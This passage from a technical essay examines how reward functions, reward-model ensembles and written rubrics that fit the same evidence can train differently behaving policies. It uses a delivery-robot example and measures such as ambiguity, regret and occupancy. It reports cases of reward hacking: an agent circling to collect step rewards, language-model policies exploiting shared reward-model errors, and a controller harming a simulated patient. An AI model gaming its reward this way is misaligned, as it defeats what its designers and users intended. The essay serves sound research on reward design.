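Only the DoorKey result is clear. The other three intervals for the reward's share start at zero and run to 63% or more, which is too wide to show that rewards matter seven times as much on KeyCorridor as on Hopper. The measurements also differ, since Wang and colleagues used the success rate for the two grid tasks and the average reward late in training for the two robots. Some of the luck on Hopper may reflect unfinished learning, because with the built-in reward alone, raising the number of training episodes from 1,000 to 1,600 nearly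 doubled the return, from 453 to 882.

The shares of variance also depend on which rewards are sampled. One of the DoorKey rewards gave the agent 0.02 points for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect these points and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. A few such rewards in a sample of five are enough to make the choice of reward account for nearly all of the variance, and without them its share could be close to zero.

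If the main problem is that some rewards don't work, generating several and keeping the best should help. Wang and colleagues had the language model write three rewards, gave each a short trial and finished training with the best one. Success on DoorKey rose from 58.3% to 92.3%, and on KeyCorridor from 31.2% to 60.1%. Cardenoso and Caarls likewise found that the average generated reward fails and that a search needs several runs to find a good one.

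Revising a single reward worked about as well as selecting the best of three. The language model was given the results of a short trial, warnings about what might be wrong and a list of common mistakes, and it could revise its code up to three times. Success reached 97.6% on DoorKey and 86.7% on KeyCorridor, but with ten runs per method, the advantage over best-of-three selection was not statistically clear. Much of the benefit seems to come from the list of mistakes. On KeyCorridor, success was 11.5% when the model was given only the trial's numbers, and 70.7% when it was also given the list but no specific warnings.

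Fuller prompts and stronger models changed the picture further. Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt that described every action and every piece of data available to the reward, and that warned against the usual mistakes. These are the success rates for first attempts, with standard deviations in percentage points:

| Model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% ± 41.8 | 52.1% ± 44.3 |
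| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% ± 28.1 | 84.2% ± 21.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% ± 1.6 | 62.7% ± 39.9 |

DeepSeek's rewards for DoorKey left almost no variation to explain. The 96% figure therefore describes one model with a brief prompt, and a designer shouldn't expect it from another model on the same task. Revising these better first attempts made no statistically clear difference for any model on either task.

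The study has a more basic limit in showing what a task statement leaves open. On the grid tasks, it measures whether agents succeed, not whether they are trying to do different things. Two DoorKey agents that always reach the goal count as identical even if one takes a much longer path. An agent that walks in circles counts as different, but because its reward was faulty, not because anyone interpreted the task that way. If the delivery designer measured only whether the parcel arrived, all nine robots would score 1 and the variance would be zero, although they take three different routes. The designer has to decompose the variance in a measure of the disputed behaviour, such as the number of people passed.

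### Counting the deliveries that change

Ambiguity and discrepancy measure how much competing models conflict with a baseline model, and both need little change to work for policies. Ambiguity becomes the share of test situations in which at least one other candidate's policy acts differently from the baseline policy. Discrepancy becomes the largest share in which any one of those policies acts differently from the baseline.

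In six of ten example deliveries, the building is empty. In the other four, there are people on routes A and B as usual. Only A and B are open in two of these four, only B and C are open in one, and all three routes are open in one. A fully trained robot would choose as follows.

| Deliveries | Routes open | w = 5 | w = 20 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (empty building) | A, B, C | A | A | A |
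| 2 | A, B | A | B | B |
| 1 | B, C | B | B | C |
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | C |

With w = 20 as the baseline, switching to w = 5 changes three of the ten deliveries and switching to w = 100 changes two. Four deliveries change under at least one of these switches, so ambiguity is 40%. Discrepancy is 30%, because the most that either switch changes is three. A robot that stopped to ask whenever the candidates conflicted would stop on four of the ten deliveries.

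Ambiguity is the share of deliveries on which the candidates disagree, so it stays at 40% whichever candidate the designer uses as the baseline. Discrepancy depends on the baseline, and rises to 40% if the baseline is w = 5 or w = 100, because those two robots choose differently on all four of those deliveries.

The gap between the two measures can be much larger. For predicting reoffending, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) reports an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17% among models within one percentage point of the baseline's error. A gap this wide means that different competing models change the predictions for different cases, so a designer who compared the baseline with only one alternative would miss most of the conflict.

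Learned policies also vary with the seed, and a delivery shouldn't count as changed because one badly trained robot went the wrong way. For models that predict probabilities, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) handles a similar problem by counting a case only if its estimate changes by at least a chosen amount. A designer could count a delivery only if the share of seeds taking some route changes by at least, say, 50 percentage points. In the three-seed example, one of the three robots with w = 20 takes route A, and all three with w = 5 do. The share changes by 67 percentage points, so the delivery still counts.

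### Comparing actions and comparing visited states

These counts treat a route as a single choice, but a robot makes a choice at every step. For two policies π and π′ in a state s, *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) measures the disagreement as

$$W(\pi,\pi' \mid s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)|$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of taking action a. For policies that never choose at random, W is 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they match. The average of W over a chosen collection of states gives one figure for the pair.

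That figure can badly understate a difference. Suppose the building has 100 positions, and robots with weights of 5 and 20 choose different actions only at the one position where routes A and B separate. Their average disagreement is 1%, but after that point they share no positions until they reach the recipient's desk. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) call this a "doorway" scenario in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*. They also describe the opposite error, in which two agents seem very different because they would act differently in places that neither can reach.

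*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives an upper limit on how far two policies can differ in the states they visit and the actions they take. The limit is 1/(1 − γ) times their average disagreement over the states that one of them visits. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 100, so the limit allows policies that disagree on just 1% of steps to visit completely different states. The paper gives no lower limit, because two policies can disagree everywhere and still visit the same states if actions don't affect what happens next.

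Chance variation in training also causes a lot of the disagreement between agents' actions. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) trained simulated cars to merge into a lane beside another car, using reward functions that differed only in the weight they gave to forward progress. They let one agent drive and checked at every step whether a second agent would have acted differently, a method from Amitai and Amir's *I Don't Think So* (2021).

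Over 1,000 drives, pairs of agents with the same reward disagreed between 1,843 and 2,910 times. A cautious agent and agents with higher rewards for progress disagreed between 1,490 and 2,779 times. These ranges overlap, so the raw count couldn't show which pairs had different rewards.

Gajcin and colleagues then filtered the disagreements by letting both agents drive separately for ten steps from each one. They kept a disagreement only if both agents strongly preferred their own action and gave similar values to the starting point and to their own end points. The filter kept no disagreements between agents with the same reward, and none involving an agent that had barely trained. It kept 182, 216 and 927 disagreements between the cautious agent and the three agents rewarded most for progress. Those three merged in front of the other car, while the cautious agent merged behind it.

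The researchers chose the filter's thresholds themselves and tested one pair of agents per setting, so the clean separation may not hold on other tasks. An agent with a mistaken reward can be as confident and satisfied as any other, so its disagreements could also pass the filter.

Comparing visited states avoids the doorway problem. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting less:

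$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the probability that an agent following π is in state s and takes action a at step t.

Apart from the constant factor 1 − γ, a policy's return is the average reward over this distribution:

$$(1-\gamma)\,J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same return under every reward of this form. But two policies with the same return under one reward can have different occupancy measures. Under a single penalty of 90 for disturbing anyone, routes A and C both return −150, but a robot on A passes three people and a robot on C passes none.

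Laidlaw and colleagues tested a simulated insulin controller under a reward that prioritised saving money. It gave only slightly less insulin than a trusted controller, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They then added a penalty for departing from the trusted controller. When they penalised differences in actions, the best version scored −73,400 on patient health, no better than the trusted controller's −72,600. When they penalised differences in occupancy measure instead, the score improved to −47,600.

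Comparing only the states that policies visit can also mislead. In a traffic simulation, one version of the penalty based on visited states alone did worse than the corresponding penalty based on actions, and the version that used both states and actions did best. The choice makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single answer to a prompt, because the answer doesn't lead to any later states.

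The simplest way to compare which states the policies visit is to divide each state variable into ten ranges and count how often each policy lands in each combination of ranges. Kanervisto and colleagues use this as a baseline, but ten variables give ten billion combinations. They propose instead fitting a set of overlapping bell curves (a Gaussian mixture) to the visited states. In an office, recording a few things that people care about may be enough.

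| Weight | Total seconds over ten deliveries | Total people passed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 630 | 10 |
| 20 | 720 | 4 |
| 100 | 840 | 2 |

The sender can understand this table without knowing anything about rewards. But it covers only what the designer thought to record, so it could miss the same things the reward functions miss. If nobody records the lift's use, the table will not show that one robot takes it past the meeting room all morning.

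### Regret under every candidate

Neither actions nor visited states show how much a difference matters. For that, the designer can calculate each policy's regret under every candidate. Different rewards may use different scales, so it helps to divide each column by its range, from the best policy in the table to the worst:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\max_k J(\pi_k,R_j)-J(\pi_i,R_j)}{\max_k J(\pi_k,R_j)-\min_k J(\pi_k,R_j)}$$

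Here $\pi_i$ is the policy trained on candidate i and $R_j$ is the reward used to evaluate it. For the delivery with people present and all three routes open, the raw regrets are 0, 20 and 75 under w = 5; 10, 0 and 40 under w = 20; and 210, 40 and 0 under w = 100. Dividing by the largest regret under each weight (75, 40 and 210) gives the following.

| Route taken | If w = 5 is right | If w = 20 is right | If w = 100 is right |
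|---|---|---|---|
| A (trained with w = 5) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B (trained with w = 20) | 0.27 | 0 | 0.19 |
| C (trained with w = 100) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The table isn't symmetrical. If the sender's weight is 20, a robot on route C does as badly as possible, but if the weight is 100, a robot on route B loses only 19% of the range. Bolouri and colleagues build this kind of table for their populations of rewards, scoring the best policy in each column 1 and the worst 0.

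*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another way to remove the scale, subtracting the ratio of a policy's return to the best return from 1, but the paper itself uses the plain difference. The ratio would give regret the wrong sign for the robot because all the returns are negative. Under w = 20, route A would get a regret of 1 − (−120/−110), or −0.09, as if it were better than the best route.

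Dividing by the range has its own weakness, because the range depends on which policies are in the table. Suppose one badly trained robot wanders for 600 seconds without passing anybody. Its return is −600 under every weight, and including it lowers route C's regret under w = 20 from 1 to 0.08, although route C has not changed. The designer should leave out agents that failed to learn, or at least keep the undivided figures alongside the table.

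In this example the undivided figures have a simple meaning, because every candidate charges one point per second. Over all ten deliveries, they compare with the number of changed routes like this:

| Weights compared | Deliveries with different routes | Regret of the higher-weight robot if the lower weight is right | Regret of the lower-weight robot if the higher weight is right |
|---|---|---|---|
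| 5 and 20 | 3 | 60 | 30 |
| 20 and 100 | 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 and 100 | 4 | 170 | 590 |

The robots at 5 and 20 differ on more routes than the robots at 20 and 100. Regret reverses this order, because taking the wrong route loses more reward on the two deliveries that separate 20 from 100. The totals for people passed agree with the route counts here, falling by six between 5 and 20 and by only two between 20 and 100.

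Regret is probably the most useful of these measures for deciding whether a difference matters, but it misses any difference that doesn't affect the reward under at least one candidate. If two robots differ only in whether they use a noisy lift, and no candidate reward depends on noise, regret is zero under every candidate. A record of the states each robot visits would still show the difference, as long as it includes use of the lift.

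### How the test situations decide the result

Each of these figures depends on both the candidates and the test situations. If the designer tested the three robots only at night, ambiguity and discrepancy would both be zero. On the four deliveries with people in the building, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy against w = 20 is 75%. The figures of 40% and 30% average over both kinds of delivery, so they would change if the office became busier.

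An average can also hide who faces the most uncertainty. In a data set on violent reoffending, Marx, Calmon and Ustun found that models of similar accuracy gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. For the same reason, a delivery designer should report results separately for each time of day and each part of the building.

Robots with weights of 20 and 40 choose the same route in all ten deliveries, so their disagreement and regret are both zero, even though they would choose different routes if route B closed. Gleave and colleagues note that, more generally, training a policy and watching it can reveal regret only in the evaluation environment.

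Making the test harder helps only up to a point. The five taxi policies that matched on five jobs and came apart at seven are an example. Gross and colleagues also tried other numbers of jobs, with these chances of finishing them all:

| Jobs | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 88% | 100% |
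| 7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 18% | 94% |
| 8 | 0% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The policies differ most in success at seven jobs, where the task is hard enough that some fail but not all. A designer who tested only at five jobs or only at nine would see no difference in success.

Two separate sets of test situations are therefore useful. One reproduces the deliveries the robot will make, in their usual proportions, to measure how often the choice of reward matters. The other contains unusual cases, such as a closed route or a crowded corridor, to test whether the candidates ever differ. Mixing the two would make the percentages meaningless, because a designer could raise the measured ambiguity to almost any level by adding more closed routes. If the robots with weights of 20 and 40 differ only when route B is closed, and route B closes one morning a year, the designer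 can reasonably ignore that difference.

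## Divergence among learned reward models and written rubrics

The delivery robot's reward is a short formula, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. Developers who train language models usually get the reward from a reward model or a rubric instead. A reward model is a neural network trained on human or machine judgements. A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria, and a language model or a program checks an answer against each one. A designer can measure divergence much as with the robot, by producing several reward models or rubrics from the same evidence, training a policy on each, and looking for prompts where the policies answer differently.

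### Learning a reward from comparisons

To collect training data for a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The network r reads a prompt x and an answer y and gives a score. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

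A one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt matters, so adding a constant to the score of every answer to that prompt gives an equivalent reward model. Comparing raw scores across models would therefore overstate their disagreement.

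Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself, usually by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The second term is a drift penalty. It measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting model π₀, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

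### Twenty-five reward models with the same accuracy

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, gave an early and clear demonstration that equally accurate reward models can disagree. They trained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch, each with a different random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same labelled data, again with different seeds. This produced 25 reward models for each combination of three model sizes and three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation, and summarising news without factual errors.

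The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data. At the largest size, average accuracy was 71.4% for Reddit summaries, 69.2% for conversations and 91.3% for factual consistency, with a standard deviation below one percentage point in each case.

The models differed more when choosing among new answers. Given 16 answers to a prompt, two reward models built on different T5 copies picked different winners more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for conversations. Two models picking at random would differ 94% of the time. A different pick may not matter if both answers are good, so Eisenstein and colleagues also had the other reward models score each winner. Models built on a different T5 copy scored it significantly lower than the model that had picked it. Models built on the same copy scored it higher than those did, because they shared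 more of the picking model's errors. Using larger reward models did not close this gap.

At intervals during reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, the researchers sampled five summaries per post and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as the policy became tuned to the reward model that trained it, particularly when the drift penalty was weak. It was lowest between models built on different T5 copies.

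A designer who varies only the fine-tuning seed will therefore underestimate how much the evidence leaves open. Varying the pretraining seed takes much more compute, because it requires training a language model from scratch.

### Errors that all the models share

Combining several reward models into an ensemble helps. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick summaries of Reddit posts, then used a larger reward model to compare them with the starting model's summaries. Summaries picked by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models raised this to 87.3% when all five were fine-tuned from the same pretrained T5 model, and to 90% when each was fine-tuned from a separately pretrained T5.

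Ensembles reduced reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward, but did not eliminate it. In the conversation data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After training against an ensemble, the policy formatted about 50% of its answers that way. Reddit summaries doubled in length. News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. All the members of each ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so measuring their disagreement would not have revealed the problem.

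*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion with five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Combining their scores cautiously nearly eliminated overoptimization, although reinforcement learning also needed a small drift penalty. But the study used a larger reward model instead of people to provide the training judgements and grade the results, so any mistake that model made about human preferences would have counted as correct. I would give more weight to the human data in *Helping or Herding?*, at least on whether shared errors remain.

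### Why a low test error can hide a high regret

A test measures a reward model's errors on the test data, but what matters for training is its errors on the answers the policy ends up giving. Let e be the learned reward minus the true one, P the distribution of the test data, and Q the distribution of the policy's own answers. A standard inequality gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[(Q/P)^2\right]}\;\times\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[e^2]}$$

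The first factor is 1 if the policy behaves just like the test data, and it grows as the policy favours things that are rare in that data. The second factor is the typical size of the error on the test data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound built from the same two factors.

Suppose a learned delivery reward matches the w = 20 formula exactly on routes A, B and C. A fourth route runs through the canteen, takes 70 seconds and passes five people, so its true return is −170. The learned reward gives it −70, because only one logged trip in 1,000 went that way. The typical error over the log is 3.2 points, and the reward orders at least 99.8% of random pairs of trips correctly. But it scores the canteen route above route B, which gets −110, so the trained robot goes through the canteen every time. The first factor is then 31.6 and the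 bound is 100 points, which is how much the learned reward overrates each canteen trip, while the regret is 60 points.

One canteen trip in the log was enough to cause this because training selects for the highest score. More generally, optimisation can concentrate on answers that the reward model scores too highly, even when the model is accurate on average (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

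Accuracy is also a poor guide to how quickly a policy will improve. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for almost any two levels of accuracy, there are reward models at those levels where the more accurate one improves the policy much more slowly. This happens when the more accurate model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the starting policy tends to write. Training relies on differences in score, so the policy improves slowly when those differences are tiny, even if the answers are ranked correctly.

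### Ten scoring heads and 160 policies

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much scores varied among ten reward models trained with the same data and settings. They trained one model on about 50,000 comparisons, froze its main body, and trained ten separate "heads" on top, each a final layer that turns the body's output into a score. On four benchmark data sets, the variance of the ten scores for the same answer ranged from about 3 to 14, with a mean above 4.

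Those figures are hard to interpret. Banerjee and colleagues showed that the heads differed by more than a constant, since the gap between the scores of a preferred and a rejected answer also varied from head to head. However, the gap would vary even if one head's scores were exactly double another's, and those two heads would always pick the same answer. Counting how often the heads picked different answers would have distinguished a difference in scale from a difference in ranking. Nine of the heads were also new layers trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of the spread may be left over from their starting values. But all ten shared one frozen body, which rules out the kind of disagreement that was largest in the T5 experiment.

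The study then trained 160 policies in each of seven settings. Half used a standard method and half used a "variance-aware" one with a stronger drift penalty on answers whose reward is uncertain. In one setting, the language model GPT-2 trained on the average of the ten heads. In the other six, a large language model gave a range of plausible scores for how pleasing a text was, and training drew a reward at random from that range. The table shows the GPT-2 setting and two of the others.

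| Setting | Variance of policies' average reward, standard | Same, variance-aware | Policies worse than the starting model, standard | Same, variance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten heads | 0.076 | 0.012 | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.18 | 0.02 | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, scored by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 | 0.04 | 48% | 41% |

Average reward was statistically the same under both methods in all seven settings. Part of the benefit may come from a stronger drift penalty overall, since policies that drift less will also vary less. The standard method multiplies the penalty by 1, while the variance-aware method multiplies it by the variance, which was usually above 3 for the ten heads.

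No policy was trained on a single head. All 80 standard GPT-2 policies were trained on the same averaged reward, so the differences among them came from chance in training. In terms of the two-way decomposition, the study measured the effect of the seed but not the effect of the reward. It shows that a single training run can easily end up worse than the starting model, but not how far policies trained on different heads would diverge.

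### How a rubric becomes a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the usual method. A language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and each criterion j has a weight $w_j$. A second language model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets the criterion ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

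One of Gunjal and colleagues' prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria, one of which is to recommend about 150 milliequivalents, well below the 780 that the standard formula gives. It also has three important criteria, one optional criterion and one common mistake to avoid. Each essential criterion has a weight of 1, each important one 0.7, each optional one 0.3 and each mistake avoided 0.9, so the total for this rubric is 5.3. An answer that met every criterion except the safe dose would still earn 4.3 of the 5.3 points, a score of 0.81.

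Training then typically uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy generates several answers to each prompt. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

### How much rubrics for the same prompt differ

Judges apply a given rubric fairly consistently. In a test reported in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), a judge checked 200 criteria five times each, 100 from a stronger model and 100 from a weaker one. The judge's verdict changed on 2% of the stronger model's criteria and 9% of the weaker model's.

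Writing the rubric again adds a second source of variation. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors in a rubric's choice of criteria from errors in the judge's verdicts. They compare rubrics written separately for the same coding task by how each one ranks the answers rather than by raw scores, since each rubric may cover different requirements.

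*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics used to train agents that call software tools. An agent attempted each of 200 requests (100 harmful, 50 sensitive and 50 benign) eight times, and each attempt was scored from −1 to 1 with every rubric. The comparison used the average score for each request. The reference was a set of rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote and people edited. The average distance from the reference scores was 0.115 for GPT-5.1's rubrics, 0.127 for Gemini-3-Pro's and 0.136 for Qwen3.5's. When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics five times, the average distance between two versions was 0.120.

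Loye and colleagues take these figures as evidence of consistency, and 0.12 is only 6% of the scale. But the reference began as GPT-5.1's output, which gave that model an advantage. The two GPT-5.1 figures are also nearly equal, so rerunning the model changed the scores about as much as human correction did.

Averaging also hides a lot. Readers can use the published averages for the five versions to compare how far apart the versions are overall and on single requests.

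| Type of request | Average gap between versions' overall averages | Average gap on a single request |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Sensitive | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Harmful | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On sensitive requests, averaging over the 50 requests hides about seven-eighths of the disagreement. The headline number is lower because half its weight comes from harmful requests, where the figure is low and the agent usually just has to refuse.

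A more serious problem is that each single-request figure is itself an average over eight attempts. Suppose one rubric for the delivery robot checks only that the parcel arrives within 75 seconds, and another checks only that the robot passes nobody. The robot makes eight trips, four by route A and four by route C. The first rubric gives 1 to each trip by A and −1 to each by C, and the second does the reverse. Both average 0, so the distance between them is 0, even though GRPO would train the robot to take A under the first rubric and C under the second.

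The distance can also overstate disagreement. If one rubric scored every attempt 0.12 lower than another, the distance would be 0.12, but GRPO training would be the same under both because it uses only score differences between attempts at the same request. The RUBAS measure counts differences that don't affect training and can miss ones that do, so the real disagreement could be smaller or larger than 0.12 suggests.

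*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found a similar effect among language models acting as judges. The judges' rankings of 32 models correlated at 0.99, but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.72. For training, it makes more sense to compare how two rubrics rank the answers to one prompt. *GenRubric* (2026) compares generated rubrics with expert-written ones in this way on 700 prompts. It uses Kendall's tau-b and checks whether the generated rubric's top answer is among the expert rubric's best.

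Which language model writes the rubrics probably also matters. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites evidence that generated rubrics are consistent within one model but differ significantly between models. The RUBAS results show much less contrast, perhaps because all three generators filled in the same template, which consists mostly of fixed checks such as whether the agent called a certain tool.

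### One rubric as a draw from many

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, offer a useful way to think about this. They treat the rubric for a prompt x as one draw from a distribution P(R | x) over possible rubrics. The reward would ideally be an average over that distribution:

$$r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim P(R\mid x)}\big[\text{score}_R(x,y)\big]$$

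Many systems generate one rubric per prompt and train on it as if it were the whole distribution of possible rubrics. Shan and Shao describe reward hacking as overfitting to that single estimate, much as a prediction model can overfit to a small sample. Gerek and colleagues similarly treat a rubric as a sample of all the requirements that a maintainer who knows the code would set.

As with sampled reward code, five rubrics from GPT-5.1 show only what that model tends to write. Two rubrics may differ because each leaves out a requirement that both writers would accept, in which case longer rubrics would converge. But the two delivery rubrics above would still conflict however much detail their writers added, because no route is both that fast and free of people.

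### Policies trained on different rubrics

A few studies have trained policies on different rubrics for the same prompts. Gunjal and colleagues had six language models write rubrics for about 4,000 medical prompts and trained a policy on each set. The policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2% on a test with criteria written by physicians. In a related comparison, a policy trained on human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, and one trained on rubrics written by a language model with access to a reference answer scored 35.9%. Each score is an average over 1,000 prompts, so policies with similar scores could be meeting quite different criteria.

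*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour. It compares the usual weighted sum of criteria with a method that sorts them into two to five groups and credits a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. "Coverage" is the score on criteria of the kind used in training, and "appropriateness" is the score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

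| Policy | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The policy trained on the weighted sum answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. The policy trained on grouped criteria wrote about 5,300 characters and met both. The grouped version also rewrites the criteria and adds conditions that cancel a group's credit, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of grouping. But grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. So two designers could agree on every criterion and still train noticeably different policies.

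The RUBAS experiments suggest that the choice of criteria can matter more than their exact weights. Safety scores changed by at most 3 percentage points when a language model chose the weights of the rubric's four parts for each request, instead of using fixed weights. Removing the part about the safety of the final response lowered the safety score by 12 points.

In one example from the same study, a user asked for as much phone space as possible by clearing "unnecessary files and apps". Agents trained with two simpler rewards deleted a camera app and a banking app, while the agent trained on rubrics asked which apps to remove. Loye and colleagues credit it with noticing the risk, but the only reason it wrote down was that it had no way to check the apps' sizes, so it may have asked without noticing the risk. A user in a hurry might also have preferred the deletion.

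No study appears to have drawn several rubrics for the same prompts, trained policies on each with several seeds, and compared what the policies do. A full RUBAS training run on an 8-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on eight graphics processors, so training with five seeds on each of five rubric sets would take under four days on the same hardware. The experimenter could then score every policy's answers under every rubric, and count the requests on which one policy deletes the apps and another asks first.

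## Judging whether a divergence is about intent

A designer who finds that two policies behave differently still has to work out why. The task statement may have left something open, but there are more ordinary explanations, and asking the sender about every difference will waste a lot of their time.

### Six causes and their tests

| Cause of the difference | Test | Result that points to this cause |
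|---|---|---|
| Coding error | Calculate the returns of a few runs by hand | The code gives other numbers |
| Reward that is hard to learn from | Score every policy under this reward | Another candidate's policy beats the one trained on it |
| Training noise | Retrain both agents with several new seeds | Agents with the same reward differ as much as agents with different rewards |
| Harmless choice | Show the person both behaviours and ask what they would give up to get their favourite | They would give up nothing |
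| Point left unsaid | Show the person both behaviours, then a similar pair some days later | They make the same choice and can give a reason |
| Point disputed or undecided | Show the pair to the other people affected, and to the same person again | The answers conflict |

Suppose a designer intends a penalty weight of 20 per person per trip, but the code applies the penalty every second that a person is in view. If each person stays in view for four seconds, the effective weight is 80, and the robot takes route C instead of B. Cardenoso and Caarls automatically check that generated reward code runs and returns output of the right shape and type, and this code would pass. A hand calculation would catch the error, because route B should return −110 and the code gives −170. Some mistakes are in the plan rather than the code, such as the reward for each forward step that taught an agent to walk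 in circles. To find those, the designer can show the trained agent to whoever wrote the reward.

A robot trained with a weight of 100 might take route B because it never discovered route C in training. Its return is −190, while a robot trained on another candidate reward takes route C and gets −150 under the first robot's reward, so the difference between them comes from poor learning. Comparing returns this way fails if no robot found route C, so in a small building it is safer to calculate the best route directly.

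Training noise can hide a difference as well as create one. In the earlier example with three seeds, one of the robots with a weight of 20 took route A. A designer who had trained only that robot and one with a weight of 5 would have seen them behave identically and missed a real difference between the rewards.

Two robots that pass a pot plant on different sides have zero regret under every candidate reward function, and the sender presumably doesn't care which side they take. But regret doesn't measure anything that no candidate includes, such as the noise of the lift, so the sender should see at least one example of each kind of difference. If the sender wouldn't wait even five more seconds to get one behaviour instead of the other, both belong in the set of acceptable policies.

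*Text2Reward* (2023) gives a typical example of an instruction that omits a detail. Someone tells a robot to open a cabinet without saying whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door. Both open it, but pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot. Similarly, the delivery sender might choose route B over route A on both Monday and Thursday because people along A are often on the phone.

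If the sender picks route A on Monday and route B on Thursday, and nothing in the building has changed, they probably haven't decided which they want. Or the sender may be quite sure about route A, while the three people who sit along it want the robot to take route C. More training can't resolve the sender's indecision or the disagreement between people.

A difference can have more than one of these causes. Errors, poor learning and noise explain where it came from, while the other three depend on what people think of it. For example, the miscoded robot that takes route C may be doing exactly what the sender wanted. The designer should fix the code but might still show the sender that trip.

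### Why two behaviours are easier to judge than a gap

A sender asked what "without disturbing anyone" means may not know what to say, but most people could choose between a 60-second trip past three colleagues and a 90-second trip past one. The argument for sampling is that it produces such pairs without anyone first having to notice the gap in the task statement.

Software researchers already use this idea. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes ClarifyGPT, a system that samples several programs for one requirement and groups them by behaviour. If there is more than one group, it treats the requirement as ambiguous.

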